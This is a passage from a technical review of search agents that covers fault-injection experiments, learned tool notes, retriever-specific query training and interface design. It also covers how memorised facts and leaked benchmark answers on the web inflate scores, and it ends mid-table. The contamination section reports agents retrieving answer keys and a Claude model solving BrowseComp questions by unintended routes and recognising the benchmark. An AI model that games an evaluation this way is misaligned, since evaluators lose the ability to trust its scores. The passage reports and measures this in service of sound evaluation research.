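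The negative relationship between accuracy and search volume did not reappear. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.12 with the number of tool calls, although this count also included opening pages. GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate agent and made the fewest calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the most, 81, and was a close second in accuracy.

Repetition did not distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones either, since both had the same mix of repeats, pivots and smaller changes. But gpt-oss-120B, the only agent that had repeated itself often on the fixed corpus, was not among the four agents in the live test, so the test had little chance of reproducing the earlier pattern.

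With four agents, even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance 8% of the time. The live test also changed the questions, the search engine and the way of judging evidence. Any of these changes could explain why Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored three points higher than Tongyi-DeepResearch on the fixed corpus but 12 points lower on the web.

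## Do agents adapt when a search tool behaves unexpectedly?

An agent can adapt by changing how it searches during a task, keeping notes about a tool from earlier tasks, or training further. The evidence is strongest for training. Models trained with a particular retriever wrote queries that found more relevant documents, and in one test this led to more correct answers. Notes helped GPT-5 in one setting and made no measurable difference in another. Within a task, some agents search more or reword their queries when the results are poor, but no experiment has shown that the rewording leads to better answers.

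### Faulty results on purpose

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool with a simulator. Each time the agent sends a query, the language model Gemma-4-31B writes one new document of about 100 words, with a title and a web address. The researchers control whether the document is relevant to the query, whether its claims are true and whether its source looks trustworthy.

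Each scenario sets a probability for each of these properties. At 50% relevance, for example, every search has an even chance of returning relevant results. Gemma writes true documents using the benchmark's own supporting evidence, and is told to introduce severe errors into false ones. An untrustworthy document has a web address from a list of misleading websites and a sensational style, but its facts are correct. An irrelevant document answers a different benchmark question. For a query about Debussy's use of orchestral colour, the irrelevant document was an accurate account of the Siege of Sparta, while the false one called Debussy a Baroque composer.

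Three annotators checked 50 documents. They agreed with the intended trustworthiness 96.4% of the time and with the intended factuality 85.5% of the time. In 13 of 69 judgements, they found errors in a document that should have been accurate, so even the best scenario probably contains some misinformation.

The experiment tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, with a limit of 100 searches per question. Six were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The rest were open agents with three to eight billion parameters, including AutoRefine, which summarises the useful evidence after each search. Stronger models from 2026 may behave differently. The table shows the share of correct answers across both sets of questions. Each column has only the named fault.

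| System | No faults | All sources look untrustworthy | Half the results irrelevant | All results irrelevant | All results false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 82.8% | 76.0% | 79.8% | 23.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 31.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% | 33.0% | 57.2% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Search-R1 | 80.2% | 79.0% | 67.0% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
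| AutoRefine | 67.4% | 70.2% | 38.4% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| DR Tulu | 59.8% | 40.9% | 55.8% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 65.8% | 56.8% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 17.0% |

Accuracy collapsed when every result was irrelevant or false. Nearly all the remaining correct answers were to HotpotQA questions, which agents can often answer from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, fewer than one answer in 200 was correct. No query could have produced a useful document in either scenario, so the two scenarios show only how an agent reacts, not that it adapted badly.

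When half the results were irrelevant, an agent could recover by searching again, and most did fairly well. GPT-5-nano at medium effort lost only three points, while Search-R1 lost 13. AutoRefine lost 29, largely because the share of its runs that ended without a properly marked answer rose from 18.2% to 41.5%. Both GPT models lost the most points at low effort, which suggests that persistence helps. However, the simulator decides at random whether each search returns irrelevant results, whatever the query. An agent could therefore succeed by sending the same query twice, while a real retriever would return the same irrelevant page.

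Sources that looked untrustworthy had little effect on Search-R1 and AutoRefine. GPT-5-mini at high effort lost 30 points because it kept searching until it reached the limit in 62.7% of its runs, up from 32.0%. This caution lowered its score only because the pages were accurate. On the web, where pages that look untrustworthy are more often wrong, the same caution could prevent errors.

### Changes in the queries

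Rousseau and colleagues also found that GPT-5-nano put phrases in quotation marks in about 30% of its queries when the results were good, and in about 50% when all the results were irrelevant. GPT-5-mini quoted phrases often in every scenario. SpiqaDR, an agent that the researchers had trained with a dense retriever, almost never did.

When the sources looked untrustworthy, the GPT systems and DR Tulu more often named a source they wanted, such as Wikipedia or a particular website, and used words such as "official" slightly more often. When the results were irrelevant, they named sources less often than usual, so they were responding to the particular fault rather than making random changes. Other agents hardly changed their queries.

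The amount of searching varied just as widely. Rousseau and colleagues measured usage as the number of tokens the model wrote, plus a quarter of those it read, plus 500 for each search. Average usage per question rose from 10,900 in the fault-free scenario to 20,500 in the three worst ones. It rose 3.5-fold for GPT-5-nano at medium effort and stayed the same for AutoRefine.

None of this shows that the new queries were better, because the simulator's faults don't depend on the query. An agent that asks for an official source is therefore no more likely to get one. To test whether rewording helps, researchers could send the original and reworded queries to the same real retriever and compare the evidence found. The result would depend partly on whether that retriever supports quotation marks.

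Noticing a problem did not reliably prevent wrong answers. When every result was irrelevant, SpiqaDR noted this in its reasoning in nearly 80% of the sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all of them on HotpotQA. It still answered wrongly in 52.2% of its runs and said it didn't know in only 38.0%. When the search tool returned false documents, it answered wrongly in 79.8% of its runs and said it didn't know in 15.2%.

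Writing out its reasoning changed how DR Tulu failed more than how often it succeeded. When its searches returned only irrelevant results, DR Tulu gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs, and many other runs ended without a valid answer. When the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning, wrong answers rose to 73.9% of runs, while correct answers stayed at about 12%.

Declining to answer can be a useful response if a wrong answer would do harm. Rousseau and colleagues therefore propose a reliability-aware score:

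$$\text{RAS}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 1-\rho & \text{if the agent declines or runs out of searches}\\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong or invalid}\end{cases}$$

$\rho$ is the product of the shares of results that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. It is zero in all three of the worst scenarios, so an agent that never answered would get a perfect score in them. Averaged over these scenarios, GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 and Search-R1 scored 0.37, although Search-R1 gave more correct answers (35% compared with 27%). The score rightly penalises Search-R1 for its many confident errors, but GPT-5-mini also got full credit for rejecting accurate documents.

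### Learned habits and real requests

Some agents may reword their queries in much the same way whatever the search tool returns. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the searches of AutoRefine and two sizes of Search-R1. The agents answered 7,405 questions from HotpotQA and about 101,000 from MS MARCO, a set of real Bing queries. They received either BM25's top three results or the top three after a neural reranker had reordered BM25's first 1,000 documents. The reranked results were usually better.

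The team classified each new query by its relation to the earlier ones. The agent could add words, remove words, repeat its last query, return to an older one or make some other change. If $n_{ab}$ is the number of times that move $b$ came straight after move $a$, the probability of $b$ after $a$ is

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{n_{ab}}{\sum_c n_{ac}}$$

where $c$ runs over every possible next move, including stopping. These probabilities were almost identical with and without the reranker. In both set-ups, agents often switched back and forth between a substantially new query and an exact copy of an old one. Pezzuti and colleagues conclude that search behaviour depends on the agent's capacity and training, and not on the quality of retrieval.

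The seven-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 is an exception in their own data. Its searches fell from about 21,700 with BM25 alone to 18,400 with the reranker on HotpotQA, and from 245,000 to 192,300 on MS MARCO. This agent therefore stopped sooner when the results were better, even though it reworded its queries in the same pattern. AutoRefine's totals barely changed, and the smaller Search-R1 made fewer than 300 searches for all the HotpotQA questions in either set-up.

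The experiment also gave agents little reason to change their query style, because both set-ups began with BM25, which retrieves only documents that share words with the query. The categories are also too broad to detect some changes. If an agent had switched from keywords to full questions, most of its new queries would have counted as "some other change".

The 14.44 million requests that Ning and colleagues collected from outside developers' agents show a similar mixture of response and habit. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions and used GPT-5-nano to label the changes between successive queries in a sample. In 37% of cases the agent moved to a related aspect of the topic, and in 32% it repeated the query with little or no change. It narrowed the query in 22% of cases and broadened it in only 9%. Nearly half of the broader queries were followed immediately by a narrower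 one.

Repeating a query brought little new evidence, since the two lists of results overlapped by 78% on average, compared with 7% when the agent moved to another aspect of the topic. Yet in fact-seeking sessions, the share of repeats rose to 43% by the ninth step. Individual agents may have become more repetitive as they got stuck, or the sessions that lasted nine steps may have come from weaker agents that repeated themselves from the start. The agents that Liu, Mao and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus repeated themselves far less, though by a different measure.

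The search tool could return between one and 100 documents, but agents changed how many they requested during only 1.35% of sessions. The developers had probably fixed the number in the harness, in which case the model had no chance to adapt.

There is better evidence that agents respond to what they read. When an agent narrowed its query, 78% of the words it added had appeared in earlier results, compared with 21% when it repeated a query with small changes. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because documents about a topic tend to contain the words an agent would use to narrow a search on it. Ning and colleagues couldn't see the agents' answers, so they couldn't tell whether any of the changes to the queries helped.

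### Notes from earlier tasks

Within one task, an agent may have too few searches to work out how a tool behaves. In *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can learn more by keeping notes across many tasks. They divided the BrowseComp-Plus corpus among nine search tools with uninformative names such as *search_1*. One tool might cover academic papers and another news articles, so an agent looking for the newspaper notice about Nora Penhale's cello lessons would first have to discover which tool searches newspapers. In a second setting, they added a tenth tool that searches the whole corpus.

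All the tools used the small dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and returned five results. The researchers set aside 83 questions for learning and kept 747 for the test. Their method, ToolObserver, begins without documentation and improves its notes in three rounds:

1. The agent answers the 83 questions using the current notes. Its instructions encourage it to try different tools when it can't tell which is best, and the software records every search and result.
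2. An editor model, GPT-5, reads these records in batches of ten, together with the correct answers. For each batch, it writes a description of each tool based on which searches helped.
3. The editor compares the descriptions from all the batches and keeps the patterns that appear in several of them. The result becomes the new set of notes.

In the test, the agent receives the final notes as the tools' documentation. Its weights never change. The table compares its accuracy using these notes to its accuracy when it had no documentation and when it had a true description of each tool.

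| Model | Search tools | No documentation | Learned notes | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nine partial tools | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | Nine partial tools and full search | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Nine partial tools | 3.1% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Nine partial tools and full search | 9.7% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

With the nine partial tools, GPT-5's notes were worth almost as much as true documentation. With the full search tool added, they gained it only 0.3 points, or about two questions. The standard error of a difference between two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ separate questions, is

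$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error for GPT-5's scores is about two points. A gain of 0.3 points is therefore indistinguishable from no gain, although Hallinan and colleagues describe it as recovering a significant part of the gap to true documentation. The 3.8-point gain with nine tools is 1.8 standard errors, so a real benefit is likely but not certain. Because both conditions use the same questions, comparing results question by question could give a more precise answer, but the paper reports only totals.

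The number of tool calls follows the same pattern. With nine tools, the notes reduced GPT-5's calls per question from 10.0 to 6.3, close to the 7.0 it made with true documentation. When the full search tool was added, it made 9.3 calls without notes, 9.5 with them, and 6.8 with true documentation. The notes seem to have lacked something important in that setting, perhaps a clear statement that one tool covered everything.

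GPT-5-mini showed the reverse pattern. Its notes made no difference with nine tools but raised its score by 3.1 points when it also had full search. Each model gained in a different setting, so the results give no clear rule for when notes help.

Another method, EasyTool, raises further doubt about what the notes contribute. It rewrites the documentation without running the tools, so it can't discover anything about them. Yet it raised GPT-5-mini's score with nine tools from 3.1% to 7.1%, a gain of about 3.5 standard errors. Hallinan and colleagues call this a chance anomaly, but the choice of questions is less likely to explain this gain than any of the gains from their own notes. The new wording alone may have changed the model's choices, an effect like the readout drift that Mu and colleagues measured. With the full search tool added, EasyTool lowered both models' scores.

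Learned notes can also be wrong. In a chess experiment from the same paper, the agent chose among four unlabelled tools that suggest moves. One tool played strongly in the opening and at random afterwards, but the notes recommended it for simplified positions, "especially endgames". The complete set of notes still raised the share of turns on which GPT-5 chose the right tool from 23.5% to 40.1%. Accurate documentation raised it to 64.4%.

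The editor in the search experiment also had the correct answers to 83 questions, which a deployed agent often lacks. Hallinan and colleagues tested learning without answers on simpler tools, such as functions that fetch the weather. They hid the functions' names and parameters but kept the descriptions. GPT-5 at first failed every task because it called the functions without any inputs. After several attempts at each task, with the editor revising the notes in between, its accuracy reached 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation. But a function usually returns an error message when it gets the wrong input, while a search tool still returns five documents for an unsuitable query, and the agent has to work out that better ones exist.

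### Training with one retriever

Yuan and colleagues gave a model much clearer feedback. They trained it to rewrite questions as search queries for one particular retriever, and rewarded it for the ranking that each query produced. The training method was GRPO, as for many search agents. The reward was nDCG@10, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

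Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $Z$ is the value of the sum for a perfect ranking. If a question has one relevant document, a query scores 1 if it ranks that document first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. The model can therefore learn from small improvements in ranking, even when two queries would lead to the same answer.

The table shows average nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, on eleven question sets from RAGBench, which also supplied the training data. The instructions in one version of the training did not mention which retriever the model was using, while those in a second version named it and described how it worked or which style would suit it. Yuan and colleagues ran the second version only for BM25 and Contriever.

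| Retriever | Original question | Trained without being told the retriever | Trained with advice about the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 56.9 |
| Contriever | 45.5 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 61.5 | 64.1 | – |

Rewards alone produced most of the improvement for BM25 and Contriever, so the model could learn what worked without knowing anything about the tool. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B had the smallest relative improvement, probably because it already handles ordinary questions well.

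A larger model, with 14 billion parameters and Contriever as its retriever, found a query style that its instructions had not suggested. It turned the question "Is it possible to be white and latino?" into the phrase *Being white and Latino*, which scored 0.965, while a reworded question scored 0.542.

The improvement also carried over to other collections. On the 14 sets of BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, rewriting for Contriever raised the average score from 28.8 to 35.0 without further training. Scores rose on eleven sets and fell on three. Two of the 14, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, were not entirely new because they had also contributed questions to RAGBench. Without them, the average still rose from 27.2 to 32.3. Yuan and colleagues reported BEIR results only for Contriever, so it is unclear whether a model trained with BM25 would do as well.

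Instructions had much less effect on a model without this training. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same advice about Contriever, its rewritten queries scored 27.4 on BEIR, lower than the original questions. Gemini is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that describing the retriever isn't always enough to make rewritten queries outperform the original questions.

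The trained model's better rankings also led to better answers in the one test that measured answer accuracy. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions after reading the top documents that Contriever returned. With 20 documents, its accuracy was 41.4% when the query was the original question and 46.9% when the trained model wrote the query. With five documents, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 43.7%. Gemini's queries raised accuracy by only about one or two points, even though they had produced slightly worse rankings than the original questions, so a higher nDCG doesn't always mean a better answer.

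Yuan and colleagues rewarded each query for the documents it found, not for a correct final answer. This may explain why their training improved the queries when most of the search training that Zhao and colleagues tested did not. Rewarding queries this way requires relevance judgments for the training questions, which many private collections lack.

Yuan and colleagues also let the trained model see the first results and write a second query. For Contriever, this raised the average by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, though individual cases could improve far more. In one example, the model searched for documents about what would happen if the dollar stopped being the world's reserve currency. Its first query, a long general essay, found nothing relevant. The results showed that the corpus contained company financial reports, and the model gradually adopted their vocabulary, reaching an nDCG of 0.94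 by its fourth query. An unfamiliar corpus calls for this kind of adaptation within a task, but the paper presents the example as a case study.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a query style learned for one retriever does not transfer reliably to another. They base this on the distance between the successful queries for each pair of retrievers. If $\phi(q)$ is a vector that represents a query, the squared distance is

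$$d^2=\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{q\sim A}[\phi(q)]-\mathbb{E}_{q\sim B}[\phi(q)]\big\rVert^2$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of successful queries for the two retrievers. When the vectors represented meaning, the distance multiplied by 100 was typically below 2. When they represented the words used, it was often above 20. The queries therefore asked for the same information in different language.

But the difference in style doesn't show how much performance a model would lose with the other retriever. Queries from the model trained for BM25 might still work better with Contriever than the original question does, because the model may also have learned to add useful names and context. The researchers didn't test each trained model with the other retriever, so the gains in the table may reflect both a better fit to one retriever and better query writing in general.

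### Redesigning the interface

Developers can change the search tool to suit the agent instead of training the agent to suit the tool. *Let Agents Design How They Search* (An, Jung and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called SearchWeaver. Despite the title, a separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, designs the interface for the search agent. The agent is GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model whose weights stay fixed.

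The starting point is the shell interface that Li and colleagues tested. Opus can add tools, prepare indexes of the corpus and rewrite the agent's instructions. If $\phi$ is an interface, $f$ the search agent, $C$ the corpus and $Q$ a set of practice questions, the aim is to find

$$\phi^*=\arg\max_{\phi}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}R\big(f(q;C,\phi),q\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the agent's answer. Opus proposes an interface, reads full records of how the agent used it on the practice questions, and then proposes another. It also sees which documents were relevant. After ten rounds, An and colleagues keep the interface with the highest average reward. For BrowseComp-Plus they used 30 practice questions and tested on the other 800.

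The chosen interface includes an index of page titles and a search tool that combines BM25 with a dense retriever. The search tool shows text from the best matches and only the titles of lower-ranked ones. Other tools find passages within a page and gather the lines relevant to each clue. The instructions require the agent to check every clue against the original text before answering.

One test question asked for a band whose founder had undergone triple bypass surgery, done voice acting and played in earlier bands named after an organ and a flower. The page for the singer King Diamond ranked 56th in the first search, so a tool that returned five results would have left it out. GPT-5.4-nano picked the name from the list of titles and confirmed that he had played in Brainstorm and Black Rose. It correctly answered Mercyful Fate, formed in 1981.

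Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 71.6% with the plain shell to 78.4%, a gain of about three standard errors. Average time spent running tools fell from 42.4 to 32.9 seconds per question. On four subjects from BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning to find the right documents, average nDCG@10 rose from 45.7 to 55.0.

Much of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus may have come from better instructions. When An and colleagues let Opus revise only the instructions, accuracy reached 75.6%. The full interface, which added access to BM25 and a dense retriever, scored 2.8 points higher. That difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the value of the new tools and indexes on this benchmark is uncertain. On the economics questions from BRIGHT, instructions alone scored higher than the full interface (41.8 compared with 38.3).

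The same interface also helped a model that was not used to design it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 60.9% with the plain shell to 73.9% with the interface, nearly twice the gain for GPT-5.4-nano. An and colleagues optimised a separate interface for each corpus and did not test whether any of them would still help after the documents changed.

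## How much of a score comes from what the model already knew?

An agent that learned an answer in training can give it however badly the search tool works. It can also guess an answer and search only to check it. If a model's training data had covered the Penhales, the model could start by searching for *Nora Penhale cello* and would need one good result instead of three.

Such knowledge makes an agent look robust. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and finds the answers to a share $s$ of the rest by searching. Its score is

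$$S=k+(1-k)s$$

Suppose an unfamiliar retriever lowers $s$ from 40% to 20% for two models. The score of a model that already knows half the answers falls from 70% to 60%, while the score of one that knows a tenth of them falls from 46% to 28%. The first model appears to have adapted better, even though success at searching halved for both.

### BrowseComp without a search tool

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many BrowseComp questions recent models could answer without tools. Each model made four attempts, and a question counted as answered if any attempt was correct. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. With tools, their scores were close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

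Counting the best of four attempts makes the closed-book scores look high. If MiniMax got each of those questions right only once, its average per attempt would be 11%. The prompt also told the models to guess when unsure. Even so, the results contradict Rousseau and colleagues' assumption in the DeepStress experiments that BrowseComp-Plus was too recent for current models to answer without documents. Six models answered between 19.7% and 44.5% of its questions that way.

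Fan and colleagues then removed all the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus and let the same six models search what was left. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Fan and colleagues argue that a good agent should keep a plausible answer when its searches find nothing. But the prompt for the search test asked for evidence from credible sources, while the prompt for the test without search asked for a guess, so some agents may have had good reason to drop an unsupported answer. Either way, a low score when searches return nothing useful doesn't show that the model didn't know the answers.

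More than half of the agents' queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their own hypotheses. But a model can form a hypothesis without remembering the answer. Kimi K2.6 used its own knowledge to come up with US states to check for an official bird, but it still had to search to find the right state.

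### A benchmark of recent facts

Fan and colleagues released LiveBrowseComp in May 2026 to reduce the influence of memory. Each of its 335 questions has at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before the team built the benchmark. The facts come from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. The team left out figures that could still change, such as a film's total revenue, and widely reported events, which models might learn about quickly.

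Annotators wrote questions around the remaining events, and a separate team removed any question that had a second valid answer, that any of three people solved within 30 minutes, or that could be answered with older pages in place of all the recent ones. The answer can be old. For example, one question uses a software vulnerability from 2026 as a clue to a vulnerability in an email marketing tool, and asks for the year of the second vulnerability, which is 2020.

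Without tools, all eleven models scored below 2%. The table shows their scores with tools, averaged over four attempts. Developers have since released stronger models.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
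| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The models' ranking also changed, with GLM 5.1 falling from fourth to seventh and DeepSeek V3.2 rising from last to sixth. Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and a similar Chinese test, BrowseComp-ZH. They conclude that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict how well a model searches.

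But most of the change comes from DeepSeek V3.2. The scores in the table give a correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp of 0.77 with all eleven models and 0.92 without V3.2. With V3.2 excluded, the BrowseComp order agrees better with LiveBrowseComp than with the Chinese test, where the correlation is 0.86.

V3.2's rise may also partly reflect a change of harness. Fan and colleagues describe a single harness for all their runs, but V3.2's older scores, 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on the Chinese test, are identical to those that *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copied from developers' reports. If Fan and colleagues copied them too, the older scores may come from a different harness than the newer ones.

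The drops don't closely match how much the models already knew, either. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions as GLM 5.1 (44.5% vs. 23.3%), yet it lost slightly fewer points on LiveBrowseComp. If memory were the main cause of the drops, MiniMax should have lost far more than GLM.

The length of the search runs changed in a way that fits the memory explanation better. On BrowseComp, agents finished a large cluster of questions within very few search turns. On LiveBrowseComp, this cluster largely disappeared, leaving a single peak at a higher number of turns. Fan and colleagues interpret the short runs as quick checks of an answer the agent already suspected, and the longer ones as real exploration. But some of the short runs may have involved easy searches, and some of the long ones may come from agents that were stuck.

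### Other reasons recent questions may be harder

Fan and colleagues also had people try questions from both benchmarks, using only web search. The participants solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time on both. This is good evidence that the two benchmarks are about equally hard for people.

They may not be equally hard for agents. All the agents used the same search service, which may have indexed new and obscure pages poorly. The team also chose facts with little coverage, so an agent that misses one page has few others to find. News may be especially hard. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI found that models gathering news are weakest at finding the relevant reports.

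EvoBrowseComp, released in June 2026, shows how question selection can also lower scores on recent questions. It has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. On the English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without them. But Wang, Wang and colleagues discarded every question that all six of their screening models answered correctly, which would make a benchmark harder no matter how recent its facts were.

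The agents also had a limit of 40 tool calls. At maximum reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded this limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower effort, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. Both tests used the same model, so memorized facts can't explain the 18-point difference.

### Closed-book scores on ClimbMix

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested each model on their ClimbMix questions with and without search tools. The last column of the table shows the fraction by which search reduced wrong answers, $(S-C)/(1-C)$, where $C$ is the closed-book score and $S$ is the score with search. This equals $s$ in the formula above when $k=C$.

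| Questions from | Model | Closed-book | With search | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.5% | 85.0% | 68% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 16.3% | 27.5% | 13% |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.0% | 16.3% | 12% |
| Total Recall QA | GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.8% | 94.1% | 56% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 66.2% | 32% |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.7% | 57.4% | 29% |
| DeepSearchQA | GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.4% | 90.1% | 67% |
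| | Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 38.0% | 19% |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 39.4% | 31% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.7% | 94.6% | 48% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 36.8% | 65.7% | 46% |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.5% | 70.1% | 59% |

On HotpotQA, search added 42.6 points to Qwen's score and 4.9 to Sol's. Sol could have gained at most 10.3 points, so the difference is weak evidence of which model searches better. The two models are much closer when compared by the percentage fall in wrong answers, which accounts for this limit.

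Both measures are still rough, because an agent can lose correct answers when it searches. If $b$ is the share of questions that a model gets right only with search, and $a$ the share that it gets right only without it, then $S-C=b-a$. On the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Sol answered 42 correctly without search and 68 with it. Search added 26 correct answers if Sol lost none of the 42, but as many as 38 if the 12 questions it missed with search were all among those 42.

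A correct closed-book answer also doesn't mean the model relied on memory when it had the tool. Sol's searches on HotpotQA found support for most of the hops, so it might have answered most of these questions even if it had known nothing about them. Knowledge can also help with questions a model gets wrong without the tool. A model that can't decide between violin and cello might guess violin without a tool, but settle on cello after one search. Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with search would credit search with the whole gain.

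Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that the closed-book scores do not show whether a model memorised the questions, knew the facts or inferred the answers. Sol must have answered some questions the team had revised, since only 37 of the 80 from BrowseComp-Plus were unchanged. But most revisions kept the original answer, so Sol might still have recognised the question. ClimbMix is meant for training models, so a model may also have read its pages in training.

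### The same questions with invented names

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured the value of memory more directly by asking the same questions in two versions of one world. They took connected facts from Wikidata and replaced the names with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then generated 6,290 documents with the invented names and made a second set by putting the real names back. Both sets have the same facts and connections, so any gap in scores should come from the familiarity of the names.

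Without documents, the models had an F1 score of about 20 with real names and almost zero with invented ones. The formula at the start of this section predicts that search will narrow this gap. With real names the score is $k+(1-k)s$, and with invented names it is $s$, so the gap is

$$k+(1-k)s-s=k(1-s)$$

which shrinks as $s$ grows. When the models could retrieve documents only once, however, the gap grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Familiar names must therefore have made the search itself more successful. Gu and colleagues found that the retriever, which used a language model to index the documents, returned fewer of the right ones when the names were invented.

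When the models could alternate between reasoning and retrieval, the gap between real and invented names was smaller than in the closed-book test, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points for Gemini. When they received all the supporting documents directly, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem with subtraction also applies to newer ones, because what a model knows can change how well it searches.

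### Finding the benchmark on the web

An agent on the live web may find the benchmark itself, with its answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave this problem its name in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents' searches returned a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15% across the three benchmarks in the study. This would change the score on a whole benchmark by roughly half a point or less.

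Other sites can hold copies too. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) looked for leaks across the web on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three kinds: search results that point to dataset or exam sites, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. Their main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found leaked answers to 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older and widely copied benchmark. On a medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam, it found leaked answers to three of 149 questions.

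Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure comes from the Humanity's Last Exam subset, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions for which its searches returned no dataset or exam sites. But those questions may have been harder. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions for which its searches returned no such sites. The three leaked answers can account for at most two of the four points.

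The agent's provisional answers give better evidence that leaked answers have an effect. On MedMCQA, they were correct 19% of the time at the step where the agent found a leaked answer, and 79% of the time at the next step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, which lowers the first figure. Leaving out the questions with leaked answers would reduce the agent's MedMCQA score from 87.3% to about 85%, so leaks could plausibly inflate scores on a widely copied benchmark by two or three points.

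Leaked answers raise a score less when the model already knows them. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

None of the six medical benchmarks was designed to test search. Anthropic found that a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 11 BrowseComp questions by unintended routes. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran these questions, the system still answered eight correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp during testing.

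### Which control handles which problem

Remembered facts and leaked answers call for different controls.

| Control | Effect on remembered facts | Effect on answers leaked on the web | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
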